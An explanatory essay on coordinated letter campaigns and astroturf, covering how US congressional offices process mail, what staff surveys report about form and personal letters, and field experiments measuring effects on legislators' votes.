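# Do Coordinated Letter Campaigns Sway Legislators and Journalists, or Are They Dismissed as Astroturf?

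## What a letter campaign is and what it can hide

Many people who write to politicians to support or oppose a bill do so because somebody asked them to. A charity, company or trade association emails its supporters to warn them that a vote is near, and supplies a link or a ready-made letter. Similar campaigns target regulators, who invite public comments on proposed rules, and newspaper editors, who choose which readers' letters to print.

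Moses, Neblo and Minozzi (2025) surveyed 1,001 US adults in *Constituent Engagement Survey Results*. About 22% said they had contacted or tried to contact a member of Congress in the past year. That is probably too high, because people tend to overstate their civic activity in surveys, and other estimates run from 8% to 15%. Half of those who had made contact had sent an email, and about a fifth had used a third-party platform such as an advocacy website or app.

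Grassroots lobbying means influencing officials by getting members of the public to contact them. It produces mass contact, which is many messages on one issue sent to the same recipient within a short time, usually at a group's request. The organiser is the group or firm that plans the campaign and recruits the senders. The sponsor pays for the campaign and may be separate from the organiser, as when a trade association hires a public relations firm to recruit the senders. Legislators care most about messages from constituents, the residents of their district, because constituents can vote them out.

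A form letter is a message that an organiser writes and many people send with few or no changes. A personalised message has content particular to its sender, such as her job or what happened to her son. She may have written it herself, or an organiser's tool or an AI model may have written it from a few facts she typed in. Coordination is the shared planning of the timing, text or targets of messages sent under different names. Both kinds of message can be coordinated, so a personal-looking letter doesn't prove that nobody organised it.

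Astroturf is a campaign made to look like spontaneous public action by hiding who organised or paid for it. Disclosure, the opposite, means telling the recipient who organised the campaign and who paid for it. Organisers who hide this information risk a backlash, in which the recipient or the public turns against the cause, or trusts it less, because of the campaign's methods.

### Senator Bentsen and the artificial grass

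AstroTurf is a brand of synthetic grass named after the Houston Astrodome, the first stadium to use it. People usually credit the word's political meaning to Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas. Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021) reprints his remark from the Washington Post of 7 August 1985. The insurance lobby had spent more than $5 million and generated 1.6 million pieces of mail against proposals to tax employees' fringe benefits and the growing value of life insurance policies. Bentsen called the mail he received "generated mail" and said that "a fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf".

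Bentsen did not invent the joke, but he was probably the one who applied it to mail. Word Histories also cites the writer Sam Smith, who complained in June 1972 that the new populism in the Democratic Party was no grassroots movement, only salesmen "hawking Astroturf". A Nebraska newspaper used the same contrast in 1976, and a columnist applied it in 1980 to a football star campaigning for Ronald Reagan.

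*Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) gives another version of the story, in which Bentsen mocks letters opposing a tax on alcohol, but leaves open whether it is accurate. The mix-up probably comes from a later remark, which Word Spy's *astroturf* quotes from the National Journal of April 1986. The Distilled Spirits Council, a trade body for liquor companies, had run newspaper advertisements with clip-out coupons opposing higher liquor taxes. Bentsen's office received 190 coupons, a third of which the senders had altered to support the increase.

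The insurers avoided defeat even though their mail was recognized as part of an organized campaign. According to Time's *Peddling Influence*, they sent Congress 7 million preprinted cards in 1985, and by the time the House passed its tax bill that December, they had by their own estimate won back about $80 billion of the $100 billion in tax breaks at stake. The campaign also included television advertising and agents around the country, so nobody can say how much the cards contributed.

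### Four things a campaign can hide

Bentsen used "astroturf" for mail that did not strike him as spontaneous, and people have used the word loosely ever since. Alloing and colleagues collected 2,120 academic articles that mention astroturfing. Only 41 had the word in the title and dealt with nothing else, and even those differ on what it covers. The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* applies the term to a lobbyist who drafts an angry letter and finds a willing local to place it in the hometown paper. The trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, as quoted by CoalSwarm, instead defines it by whether the recruits were uninformed or deceived. A lobbyist's letter placed by a well-informed local is therefore astroturf by the first definition but not by the second.

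It is more useful to ask what the recipient does not know. A campaign can hide any of these facts while being open about the rest:

1. that the organiser supplied the text;
2. who organised the campaign;
3. who paid for it;
4. whether the named sender exists and agreed to the message.

The insurers' cards were preprinted, so nobody could have taken them for a voter's own writing. The liquor coupons came from a trade body's advertisements, and the senders were real people, some of whom crossed out the message and wrote the opposite. If astroturf requires a hidden organiser or sponsor, neither of the campaigns that made the word famous is a clear example.

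Suppose a legislator receives two identically worded letters opposing a cut to dairy subsidies. One is from a farmer who got the text from her trade association, read it, agreed with it and signed. The other bears the name of a man whom a lobbying firm picked out of a directory and never asked. If the legislator's office calls them both, the farmer will say that she opposes the cut, and the man will say that he has never heard of the subsidy. The farmer's letter gives her real opinion and misleads the office, at most, about who chose the words, whereas the other letter attributes to the man an opinion he never expressed.

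Forging letters to fake public support is an old tactic. Sager (2011) cites Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, in which Cassius forges letters in different handwriting so that Brutus will think the citizens of Rome want him to act. Sager also cites a Washington lobbying firm working for the coal industry that was caught sending bogus letters to members of Congress.

Some messages come from real people who only weakly agree with what they send. *Congress’ Mailbag*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times report, describes a card that asked Senator Pete Wilson of California to protect the domestic shoe industry. His office answered it, and the sender wrote back that he or she was only 12 and did not get to think about foreign policy. In Florida in 1998, according to a newspaper report that Word Spy quotes, the governor's telephone operators grew suspicious of callers who seemed to be reading from instructions.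 When pressed, the callers said that they were sugar cane workers, and that somebody had told them they would lose their jobs if the governor vetoed certain bills. Their worry was real, but whether they had meaningfully agreed to the message depends on whether what they had heard was true.

By phoning the sender, an office can establish whether the sender exists and agreed to the letter, and it will often learn that the text came from somewhere else. Phoning is a much worse way to identify the sponsor, even if the office confirms every name, because the senders may not know who the sponsor is. The farmer knows that her association wrote to her, but she may have no idea that a supermarket chain paid for the mailing.

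### One email in a congressional office

Offices rarely call anyone, because they have too much mail. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, estimates in *Advocacy organizations are focusing on ease and efficiency when lobbying Congress* that form email campaigns make up 70% to 90% of constituents' messages to members. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times put preprinted and computer-generated mail at half or more of the total. The newer estimate can be right even though only a fifth of those who contacted Congress said in the survey that they had used an advocacy platform. One person on several mailing lists can send dozens of form emails a year, and many people who used a group's form will remember only that they sent an email.

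Suppose a woman in Ohio gets a message from a wildlife charity about a bill. She follows the link, enters her name and address, and presses send. The charity's software uses the address to find her representative. It may then send her email through Communicating with Congress, a channel that carries advocacy groups' mail into House offices' databases separately from other messages.

The office first checks her address, since many offices set aside mail from outside the district, which can outnumber mail from constituents. During the 1987 fight over Robert Bork's Supreme Court nomination, Senator Howell Heflin of Alabama received more mail about it from California than from his own state, an aide told the Los Angeles Times.

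Her email then goes into the log. Abernathy found in *Managing constituent correspondence* that 95% of the offices sampled recorded all letters and emails, while 79% recorded phone calls. The entry is short. Samantha McDonald, who surveyed staff from 26 offices for the study behind LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, gives "Pro/Con H.R. X" as a typical description, where "H.R. X" is a House bill number. A junior staff member or intern groups the email with similar ones, often using software, and the batch is added to a count.

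The count may go into a mail report, an internal summary of what constituents are writing about. Abernathy (2015), in *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices*, surveyed staff from 107 House offices and found that about two thirds compiled a report weekly and 8% never did. Around half listed only the top issues, commonly the top three or five, so a small campaign in a busy week would not appear. A quarter quoted constituents' own words. The report reached the chief of staff in 78% of offices and the member in 50%. Practice varies a great deal, and Abernathy records a remark that there are "435 different ways it's done", one for each seat in the House.

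Finally, staff look for an existing reply on the topic. If there is none, somebody drafts one and a senior colleague approves it. The woman in Ohio gets the same note as everybody else in her batch, thanking her for writing and setting out the member's position.

Correspondence uses half of the resources in many congressional offices, and the Congressional Management Foundation says that the workflow has hardly changed in 40 years. AI may soon change that. By the time of a hearing on constituent engagement, 150 members' offices had licences for Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, and every office was to have access from January (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

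The office ends up counting a form email as one more mark for or against a bill. It may well do the same with a personal letter, but a personal letter has some chance of being quoted to senior staff or the legislator, which is one reason to write one. The other reason is that the office can learn something from a letter about the people who did not write.

### Why effort carries information

An office that receives 5 letters about a bill wants to know how many others in the district feel the same and will remember at the next election. The letters are a sample of opinion in the district, and their value as evidence depends on how they came about.

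Say that the office has two possibilities in mind. If concern about the bill is wide, it expects 5 unprompted letters, and if concern is narrow it expects 1. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on them.) When people decide to write independently of one another, the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of such events, gives the chance of receiving exactly 5:

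- if concern is wide, e⁻⁵ × 5⁵ / 5! ≈ 0.175;
- if concern is narrow, e⁻¹ × 1⁵ / 5! ≈ 0.0031.

Dividing one by the other gives about 57, so the 5 letters are about 57 times as likely if concern is wide than if it is narrow. An office that had thought narrow concern ten times as likely as wide concern should now think wide concern nearly six times as likely as narrow.

Now suppose that an organiser with a good mailing list would have produced 5 letters whether concern was wide or narrow. The chance of seeing 5 letters is then the same in both cases, so the ratio is 1. The letters should not change the office's estimate of how wide concern is, even if they are all sincere.

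An organiser who hides coordination stands to raise the ratio from 1 to 57, but the ratio falls quickly if the office suspects a campaign. If the office sees a one in ten chance of a campaign that would bring in 5 letters on average whatever the district thought, the ratio drops to about 9. At even odds it is about 2. The office applies the same discount to letters from people who wrote entirely on their own, because it cannot tell them apart from the rest.

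Effort matters because it makes the organiser's job harder where few people care. Almost anybody on a mailing list will click a button, so an organiser can get 5 clicks in nearly any district. It is difficult to get 5 people to spend half an hour explaining how a bill would affect them unless they care about it. Letters that take effort to write are therefore scarcer where concern is narrow, even when a group has asked for them, and the ratio stays above 1. Douglas Johnson of the National Right to Life Committee, an anti-abortion group, told the Los Angeles Times that one short handwritten letter might carry the weight of 10 form letters. That was a campaigner's rule of thumb, though congressional staff also rate personal messages well above form ones. This reasoning depends on the effort being real, and a tool that produces a personal-looking letter in seconds removes that effort.

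Disclosure can restore some of the missing information. If the charity tells the office how many constituents it wrote to, the office can distinguish 5 replies out of 50 from 5 out of 5,000.

A ratio of 1 also applies only to the question of how widespread concern is. An office can learn from form mail that an organiser has money and a long list of voters, which a politician may take seriously in itself. In 1983 banks gave their customers postcards protesting against a new withholding tax on interest and dividends. Congress received an estimated 22 million cards and letters, and both houses repealed the tax before it took effect, against the wishes of President Reagan and the leaders of both parties.

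A letter can also contain an argument or a fact, and then it hardly matters how many people sent it or who suggested that they write. A service station worker wrote to Representative Anthony Beilenson of California that government employees with taxpayer-funded credit cards were filling up at the more expensive full-service pumps. Beilenson's office could check the claim itself, so one letter was enough for him to begin looking into whether the practice could be banned.

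## What congressional staff say about form letters and personal ones

Most of the evidence on how congressional offices weigh their mail comes from asking the staff who handle it. In the late 1990s, as charities were adopting email, the advocacy group OMB Watch surveyed 37 congressional offices. When considering a policy position, staff took personal letters sent by post most seriously, followed by visits and phone calls, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Report Says Charities’ E-Mail Is Unlikely to Sway Congress* (1999). The Congressional Management Foundation has since asked larger groups of staff a similar question three times.

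### Three surveys, 2004 to 2015

*Communicating with Congress* (Fitch and Goldschmidt, 2005) describes the first and largest of these surveys. Between August 2004 and May 2005, the Congressional Management Foundation collected answers from 99 House chiefs of staff, 187 House staff who worked on correspondence, and 54 Senate managers. It asked how much influence various kinds of contact might have if their member had "not already arrived at a firm decision" on an issue. Of the 335 who answered this question, 44% said individual postal letters would have "a lot" of influence, but only 3% said the same of form letters.

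The gap is much smaller when the middle answer, "some" influence, is included. Another 52% of staff chose it for individual letters and 62% for form letters, bringing the totals to 96% and 65%. Individual letters lead by nearly 15 to 1 on the top answer alone and by about 3 to 2 on the combined totals. Only 35% of staff said form letters would have no influence at all, so citing just the 3% who chose the top answer could wrongly suggest that staff ignore form letters.

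The Congressional Management Foundation's *Communicating with Congress* (2011) reports on a survey of 260 congressional staff conducted from October to December 2010. The survey asked 194 managers and mail staff how much influence different kinds of messages have. For individual emails, 19% chose "a lot" and 69% chose "some", compared with 1% and 50% for form emails. Staff rated individual postal letters about the same as individual emails, with 20% choosing "a lot".

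The two surveys differed in their wording and in their mix of staff, so the change in results doesn't show that personal letters lost half their force in six years. The top answer was "a lot of influence" in the first survey and "a lot of positive influence" in the second. Staff who think a letter can also put a member off would be less likely to choose the second wording.

In 2015, the Congressional Management Foundation surveyed about 190 chiefs of staff, communications directors, legislative directors and legislative assistants. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) reports only the combined share who expected emails to have some or a lot of influence on an undecided member: 92% for individual emails and 56% for form emails.

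| Survey | Source | Answers on influence | Individual emails: some or a lot | Form emails: some or a lot | Doubt that senders consented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | Fitch and Goldschmidt | 335 | 94% | 63% | 49% |
| 2010 | Congressional Management Foundation | 194 | 88% | 51% | 53% |
| 2015 | Fitch and colleagues | about 190 | 92% | 56% | 47% |

The last column shows the share who agreed that most form campaigns go out without the sender's knowledge or approval. Changes in that share mean very little, because even a random sample of 190 people has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and these samples were not random. But the gap of 30 points or more between individual and form emails is too large and consistent to be an accident of sampling.

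The influence question doesn't specify the number of letters, though. A chief of staff could rate individual letters above form letters and still give more attention to 5,000 form letters than to 3 individual ones. *Congressional Management Foundation Resources*, a page of training material from the climate group Citizens' Climate Lobby, credits the Foundation with finding that 16% of staff thought fewer than 50 form emails would make their office consider the action requested, while 70% thought fewer than 50 personalised emails would.

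The page gives no year or sample for these figures. It describes the 70% as the share who said fewer than 50 would get the office's "attention", which is easier to get than consideration. If the two questions did match, a small local group could hope to be heard by writing its own letters, but would probably need a mailing list to be heard as well with form letters.

### What makes a letter personal

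Staff seem to care more about information than style. In the 2015 survey, 91% said it was helpful for a message to explain how a bill would affect the district or state, but only 9% said messages frequently did so. For personal stories, the figures were 79% and 18%. Half said constituents often gave their reasons for supporting or opposing a bill, so reasons alone will not make a letter stand out much.

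A writer can start from a form letter. Fitch and Goldschmidt advise that an office learns something about a constituent's feelings from even one relevant personal sentence added to a generic message. One House staff member explained the preference for personal messages by saying the reader knows the author "was truly motivated by the issue". This is the reasoning about effort from the previous section, and it holds only if the sender did the writing.

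An organiser can help people include everything on the staff's list without hiding its own involvement. A trade association, for example, can send its members the number of local jobs at stake, ask each of them to add what the bill would do to her own business, and put its name at the bottom of the letters. The letters would then contain most of what staff say they are missing.

### The suspicion that nobody sent the letter

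In the first survey, the Foundation also asked staff whether they agreed that "most identical form communications campaigns are sent without the constituent's knowledge or approval". About half agreed, a quarter disagreed, and a quarter did neither. One House chief of staff complained of spending a lot of time replying to form letters, only to find that the constituents had not sent them.

The share of staff who held this belief hardly changed in ten years. In 2010, 53% agreed and 22% disagreed. For 2015, Fitch and colleagues write "more than half" but then give the figure as 47%. One of the two must be a mistake, but either would be close to the earlier results.

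Staff who believe that most form campaigns are sent without constituents' consent are probably mistaken. Fitch and Goldschmidt found that most form messages did come from constituents, or had their consent at some stage. They think staff generalise from a few bad experiences, in which someone who got a reply denied or could not remember having written. For example, if an office answers 1,000 form emails and 1% of the senders have forgotten clicking the button, it gets 10 baffled replies and hears nothing from the 990 who remember. One House mail manager described an office that checked, found that people were taking action, and decided that the form letters deserved answers.

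Fitch and Goldschmidt called this research preliminary, and they did find some practices that fall between consent and forgery. Some groups held messages back to deliver them all at once. Others treated a single signature on an online petition as permission to send repeated emails or faxes in the signer's name. Those signers had agreed to something, but they might be surprised to learn how many messages their senators had received from them. Fitch and Goldschmidt judged such cases to be exceptions.

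In the same survey, 89% of staff were interested in a way to distinguish messages that constituents took action to send from messages that a group generated using its membership list, and 76% wanted constituents to receive a copy of their own message from the group. Staff were most interested (92%) in knowing which organisation was behind a campaign.

Staff gave two reasons for wanting to know which group was behind a campaign. When thousands of faxes jam the machine, the office wants to know whom to call. Staff also said their reply depends on who the group is. A Senate chief of staff said that a message about health care would get a different reply if it came from a seniors' group than if it came from a health insurer.

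Advocacy groups objected to this. The Center for Effective Government's *Study Points to Improvements in Communication With Congress in Digital Age* reports that many of them believe a citizen who takes the time to send a letter is concerned enough to get involved, whoever wrote the words, and it asks why the origin of the text should affect the reply. This is a fair point about the individual citizen, but an office that uses the letter to judge wider opinion has good reason to ask who prompted it.

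Congressional staff told Fitch and Goldschmidt that few letter campaigns identified themselves, and that many staff had learned to trace the source before replying. One House correspondence staffer described the groups behind "mass spam" as adversaries, especially when they made an effort to stay anonymous. These answers show that discovering a hidden organizer annoys staff, but not how often they discover one, because staff can't report campaigns they mistook for spontaneous mail.

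### Junior staff and state legislatures

The Foundation's later surveys leaned towards senior people. Samantha McDonald got a much bleaker account from the junior staff who log the mail in 26 offices. McDonald writes for LegBranch that these staff found the vast majority of calls, emails and faxes irrelevant to policy decisions. They said constituents were often misinformed, wrote at the wrong time, or raised matters that the member was not working on. They also said that low-effort advocacy technology had made electronic messages much less valuable. McDonald concludes that contact from constituents "rarely influences policy" and that offices use it mainly to monitor rough sentiment.

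In *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress*, the Congressional Management Foundation welcomed McDonald's study and disclosed that McDonald was a former research assistant who had done some of the work in its offices. It also warned that the findings could not be applied to senior staff, who are more likely to advise members on policy. The title mentions only mass email, but McDonald's conclusion also covers telephone calls, letters and social media, which makes it awkward for anyone who recommends personal letters.

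The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Junior staff see all the messages, most of which go no further than the database. Senior staff see the few that somebody thought worth passing on, and the Foundation asked them only about undecided members. Personal letters that reach a senior adviser could matter quite often, even if most personal letters have no effect. For someone deciding whether to write, the junior staff's experience may be the better guide to a letter's chances of mattering.

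State legislative offices are smaller, and there is less evidence about them. Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* summarises a 2004 study for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA), in which researchers held 77 telephone interviews with legislative offices in 10 states. About two thirds of the interviews were with staff and the rest with legislators. The vast majority were annoyed by form letters, form emails and mass faxes. Yet some offices tallied these and gave them the same weight as personal messages, especially when they came from constituents. A constituent's form email ranked above a personal message from a non-constituent.

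The ASPCA interviews also suggest that contact can annoy staff and still influence them. Offices preferred emails and letters to other kinds of contact and found phone calls disruptive, but they considered calls and visits more effective. Much of the advice to avoid form letters rests on complaints about the workload, which don't show that the letters fail to influence staff.

### How a weak letter still counts

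Staff can consider a form letter unpersuasive and still count it, because they also track how much mail comes in. Suppose an office gets 600 form emails supporting a bill on shellfish imports and 12 individual letters opposing it. The software logs them all, and the bill tops the weekly mail report with 612 contacts. When the chief of staff asks about the bill, a legislative assistant answers by quoting two of the individual letters. That assistant could truthfully say in a survey that the form emails had some influence and the individual letters had a lot.

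The member might never learn that the count was 600 to 12. Abernathy found that 89% of House offices tagged contacts by issue, but only 65% noted which side the constituent took. Only 9 offices said that their mail reports gave the split between support and opposition. In many offices, then, a form campaign mostly draws attention to an issue, which is more useful to a group whose bill is being ignored than to one trying to show which side has more supporters.

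Offices also treat some kinds of form mail differently from others. In 2004–05 the Foundation asked what happened to messages that agreed with the member's position. Among House correspondence staff, 91% said their office answered form emails, 5% said it only counted them, and 4% said it did neither. In the 25 Senate offices that replied, the figures were 64%, 20% and 16%. The Senate offices were least likely to answer form postcards and telegrams; 24% answered them, 40% only counted them, and 36% ignored them.

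The format of a message has little effect on how persuasive staff find it, but emails are much more likely to be counted than postcards, mainly because software can extract the name and address from an email, whereas someone has to type them in from a postcard. Sending the same message three ways doesn't help, since most offices count repeated messages from one person as a single contact.

Letter totals matter to politicians because, as the Center for Effective Government pointed out, members need large numbers of people to re-elect them. The Center doubted that well-reasoned letters always carry more weight than raw numbers. Fitch and colleagues acknowledge that high-volume email campaigns give an office some sense of constituents' opinion, but staff told the Foundation that these campaigns were not effective on their own.

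### How far to trust the answers

All these figures are based on what staff said would influence someone else, usually their boss. The respondents had also chosen to take part. Fewer than a quarter of House offices answered the 2004–05 surveys, chiefs of staff helped pick which correspondence staff took part, and Fitch and Goldschmidt say that none of their data are representative.

Staff have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much letters matter. Anyone who works for an elected politician will want to say that constituents matter, and nearly all the senior managers in the first survey called answering them a high priority. The same people were struggling with the volume of mail. One House correspondence staffer told the Foundation that overwhelming the office with form letters "does more harm than good" for a cause. That may be true, but an overworked staffer would also want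 advocacy groups to believe it.

An experiment avoids some of this. In August 2016 Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed 101 senior congressional staff, about a tenth of those they approached, and asked them to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill. The researchers randomly varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200), whether the wording was very similar or different, and who the writers said they were. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody had to state a general preference for personal letters.

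Similar wording made staff less likely to say they would mention the letters to the member, by about half a point on a four-point scale, and reduced the weight they would give the letters in their advice by almost as much. Going from 2 letters to 20 raised the likelihood of a mention by nearly a full point. Going from 20 to 200 added a little under half a point, though that increase could be chance. Very roughly, then, an organiser would need ten times as many letters to offset the effect of similar wording on mentions. The number of letters had less effect on the weight staff would give them, and 200 letters did not clearly carry more weight than 20.

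Staff discounted the similar letters even though they did not think them any less representative of constituents. Staff were also not good judges of what is representative. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) found that they saw correspondence from businesses as more representative of constituents' preferences than letters from ordinary constituents, and that contact with donors and interest groups can lead staff to misjudge what constituents want. These findings, along with staff's unfounded belief that most form letters are sent without consent, give reason to doubt that staff judge their mail as well as they think.

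The Foundation trains advocates, so it has an interest in showing that training matters. Fitch and colleagues devote part of their report to a course, paid for by the food bank network Feeding America, that gave participants more than 40 hours of instruction in dealing with Congress. They end by recommending that organisations invest in training citizens, and a finding that mass email works well would weaken that recommendation. However, the Foundation also published numbers that don't help its case, including the majorities of staff who said form emails had some influence, and it acknowledged its own doubts about the consent complaint. The experiment, by researchers outside the Foundation, also supports its findings on wording. The ranking of personal letters above form ones is therefore fairly reliable, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

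### Staff and their mail since 2025

More recent evidence fits the earlier pattern but adds little new data. Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, testified to the House in December 2025. Neblo (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, says that cheap digital channels can make messages seem less authentic to staff, and that staff report being influenced by personalised input. His new polling was of the public, so the staff surveys of 2015 and 2016 are still the main evidence, and both predate the AI models that can now write a personal-looking letter for anyone.

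Lawmakers and their staff also use AI to sort constituent mail, among other jobs, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August. In one case it described, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida had pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of the annual defence bill. Luna was unbothered and said that most staff use such tools.

Neblo expects AI to help offices tally opinion and find trends across thousands of messages, but warns that careless use could favour "the loudest or most automated voices". If an office uses the software only to count the messages on each side, a mother's account of her son's illness will count for no more than a form email. If the office uses it to find the most striking local stories, it could find letters that an intern would have skipped, but it would also pick up invented stories.

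## Experiments that measured legislators' votes

Staff can report what they think would influence their boss, but they may be wrong. A stronger test is to compare how legislators vote when constituents write to them with how they vote when nobody writes. Ordinary campaigns rarely allow that comparison, because organisers choose which legislators to contact.

### Why the targets have to be random

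In 1984 the US House voted 323 to 53 to spend $10 billion on cleaning up hazardous waste, but the bill died in the Senate. A year later the House dropped a similar bill in favour of a much weaker one. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, then mobilised its network in more than 200 congressional districts, and after five months of pressure the House passed a stronger version by 391 to 33. *Talking to Congress*, an evidence review from the volunteer research programme AI Safety Camp, gives this as an example of what constituents can achieve. The campaign may have won the vote, but most of the House had supported a cleanup in 1984. The Sierra Club was therefore asking many members to return to an earlier position, and it is impossible to know how many would have done so without the campaign.

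Comparing the votes of legislators who received letters with the votes of those who didn't can misstate the letters' effect, because groups choose whom to write to. Suppose a group's supporters write to the 40 of a state's 100 legislators it considers persuadable. Thirty of the 40 (75%) vote for the bill, compared with 15 of the other 60 (25%). If the 30 were going to vote yes anyway, which is why the group chose them, the letters caused none of that 50-point difference. The comparison can also understate the effect. A group that writes only to its opponents may win some of them over and still find that the legislators it contacted voted against it more often than the rest.

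Random assignment solves this by having a computer, rather than the group, pick which legislators hear from constituents. The legislators who are picked and those who are not will then differ only by luck before the campaign begins, and researchers can calculate how big a difference luck is likely to produce. The drawback is that the organiser has to leave some legislators alone during a fight over a real bill. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University found two coalitions that were willing to do this.

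### Emails in New Hampshire

The first was Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, which wanted smoke-free workplaces. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, describes how Bergan randomly assigned 120 state legislators either to a group that would get emails or to a control group. The coalition's software let it direct supporters' emails to the first group only. Bergan then compared how the two groups voted on two pivotal votes. (Magee writes as if the 120 were the whole legislature, but New Hampshire has 424 legislators, so the experiment covered fewer than a third of them.)

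*Ask the expert* (Bergan, 2023) reports that the emails raised support by an estimated 20 percentage points. The legislators who got them received only about three each on average, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, according to the same post, so three emails is one for every thousand residents. For a member of the US House, who represents more than 750,000 people, the same proportion would be over 750 emails.

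An experiment on 120 people can't pin down an effect very precisely. If they were split evenly and the votes were close, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.09, or 9 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it would run from roughly 2 points to 38. This is a rough calculation, not Bergan's own, but it gives an idea of how precise an experiment of this size can be. The emails probably helped, but the effect may have been very large or very small.

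Bergan's 2009 paper ended by suggesting that phone campaigns might work even better, because legislators tell pollsters they pay more attention to calls and visits than to emails. Bergan's next experiment used phone calls. Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) reprints the 2009 paper's conclusion.

### Calls in Michigan

In 2011 the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan campaigned for a bill that would require public schools to adopt an anti-bullying policy. The bill was named after Matt Epling, a teenager who killed himself in 2002 after being bullied. Bergan and a colleague, Richard Cole, randomly assigned each of the state's 148 legislators either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls.

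Bergan explains that staff at a political consulting firm phoned people in the chosen districts, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The staff connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. On the final vote, legislators assigned to any of the three call groups were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those in the control group.

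For a group of 100 legislators, that means about 12 extra votes if constituents call all of them. The calls would raise a bill from 45 votes to 57, enough to pass, but would only widen the margin for a bill that already had 70.

*Writing Your Representatives* describes the Michigan result as statistically significant. If that refers to the usual 5% standard, the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Such intervals normally extend equally far on both sides of the estimate, so this one must also stay below twice the estimate, or 24 points. For 100 legislators, the widest possible interval runs from just above 0 extra votes to just under 24. The bill that started with 45 votes could therefore finish with anywhere between 45 and 69, and it would fail at the lower end of that range.

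The comparison may also understate the effect of the calls. A legislator who got 30 calls about bullying may have mentioned them to a colleague in the control group, and that may have swayed the colleague's vote.

More calls did not produce more support, and the group assigned 65 calls showed a slightly weaker effect than the others. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely, outside a few prominent issues, that a handful of calls may be enough. Congressional staff reacted similarly in the 2016 survey experiment, where 200 letters did not clearly have more influence than 20. But Michigan's legislature is too small to show much about how the number of calls matters. Four equal groups would have had 37 members each, and chance could easily produce a 16-point gap between two such groups even if the expected share of yes votes was 85% in both. It would be surprising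 if the extra calls had helped a lot, but a small benefit could have gone undetected.

The same goes for the finding that the calls worked equally well on both parties, both sexes, and members with safe and competitive seats. The experiment detected no difference between these groups, but it could only have detected a large one.

The legislators may not have known that a firm was behind the calls. Its script asked constituents to give their name and urge support for the bill, but did not ask them to mention the Alliance or the firm. The firm also spread the calls evenly over two weeks, so an office that logged one or two a day could easily have taken them for spontaneous concern. Every caller was a real constituent who had heard what the bill was about and agreed to speak, so the calls expressed opinions the callers held.

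### Telling legislators what their district thinks

Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested whether such contact works because legislators don't know what their constituents want and are willing to act on it when they find out. Before a special session of New Mexico's legislature in the summer of 2008, they surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. They found that those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents.

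Legislators in this experiment learned whether their districts liked the proposals, but nobody urged them to vote either way. This makes the result hard to explain by pressure alone, and suggests that ignorance of public opinion constrains legislators.

Legislators can know very little about opinion in their districts. *Talking to Congress* quotes figures from a study of Congress by Miller and Stokes (1963), which correlated the opinion in each district with what its representative believed the opinion to be. A correlation of 1 would mean that representatives' beliefs matched district opinion perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.19 for foreign affairs and 0.17 for social welfare, but 0.63 for civil rights, the most charged issue of the time. A legislator has more to learn from a letter about an issue that gets little attention than from one about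 an issue that everybody in the district is already arguing over.

If legislators use constituents' calls as a substitute for a poll, they are relying on a poor measure of opinion. The New Mexico survey included people who opposed the spending, whereas the Michigan firm connected only those who agreed to support the bill. A campaign like the Michigan one could move legislators away from their district's opinion as easily as towards it.

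Legislators may also have taken the calls as a warning that somebody was organising voters and watching the vote. The Michigan results are only weak evidence against this explanation. Legislators in competitive seats have the most to fear from organised voters, but they did not respond noticeably more than the others.

Officials are more skeptical of constituents who disagree with them. Bergan describes two online surveys in which Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes showed state and local officials a letter from a fictional constituent, randomly varying which side the writer took. Officials rated writers who disagreed with them as less knowledgeable. Bergan, Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan ran a similar test, showing elected local officials an email about raising the minimum wage. They asked whether the writer understood the issue, was representative of the community, was sincere and held the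 view strongly, and whether the email was a form letter. Officials gave writers who disagreed with them worse ratings on all five questions.

An official's suspicion that a message is a form letter may therefore depend partly on whether the official likes its content. In some versions of the email, the writer summarised and cited a study. Officials rated that writer as understanding the issue better, and their other ratings did not fall. Claiming to have read a lot about the subject helped less. However, the officials were rating imaginary people, and the experiment did not measure whether the citation would have changed a vote.

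### Lobbyists with research reports

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes four experiments conducted with three lobbyists between 2016 and 2018 in two unnamed state legislatures, one in the South and one in the North. None found that the lobbyist had any effect.

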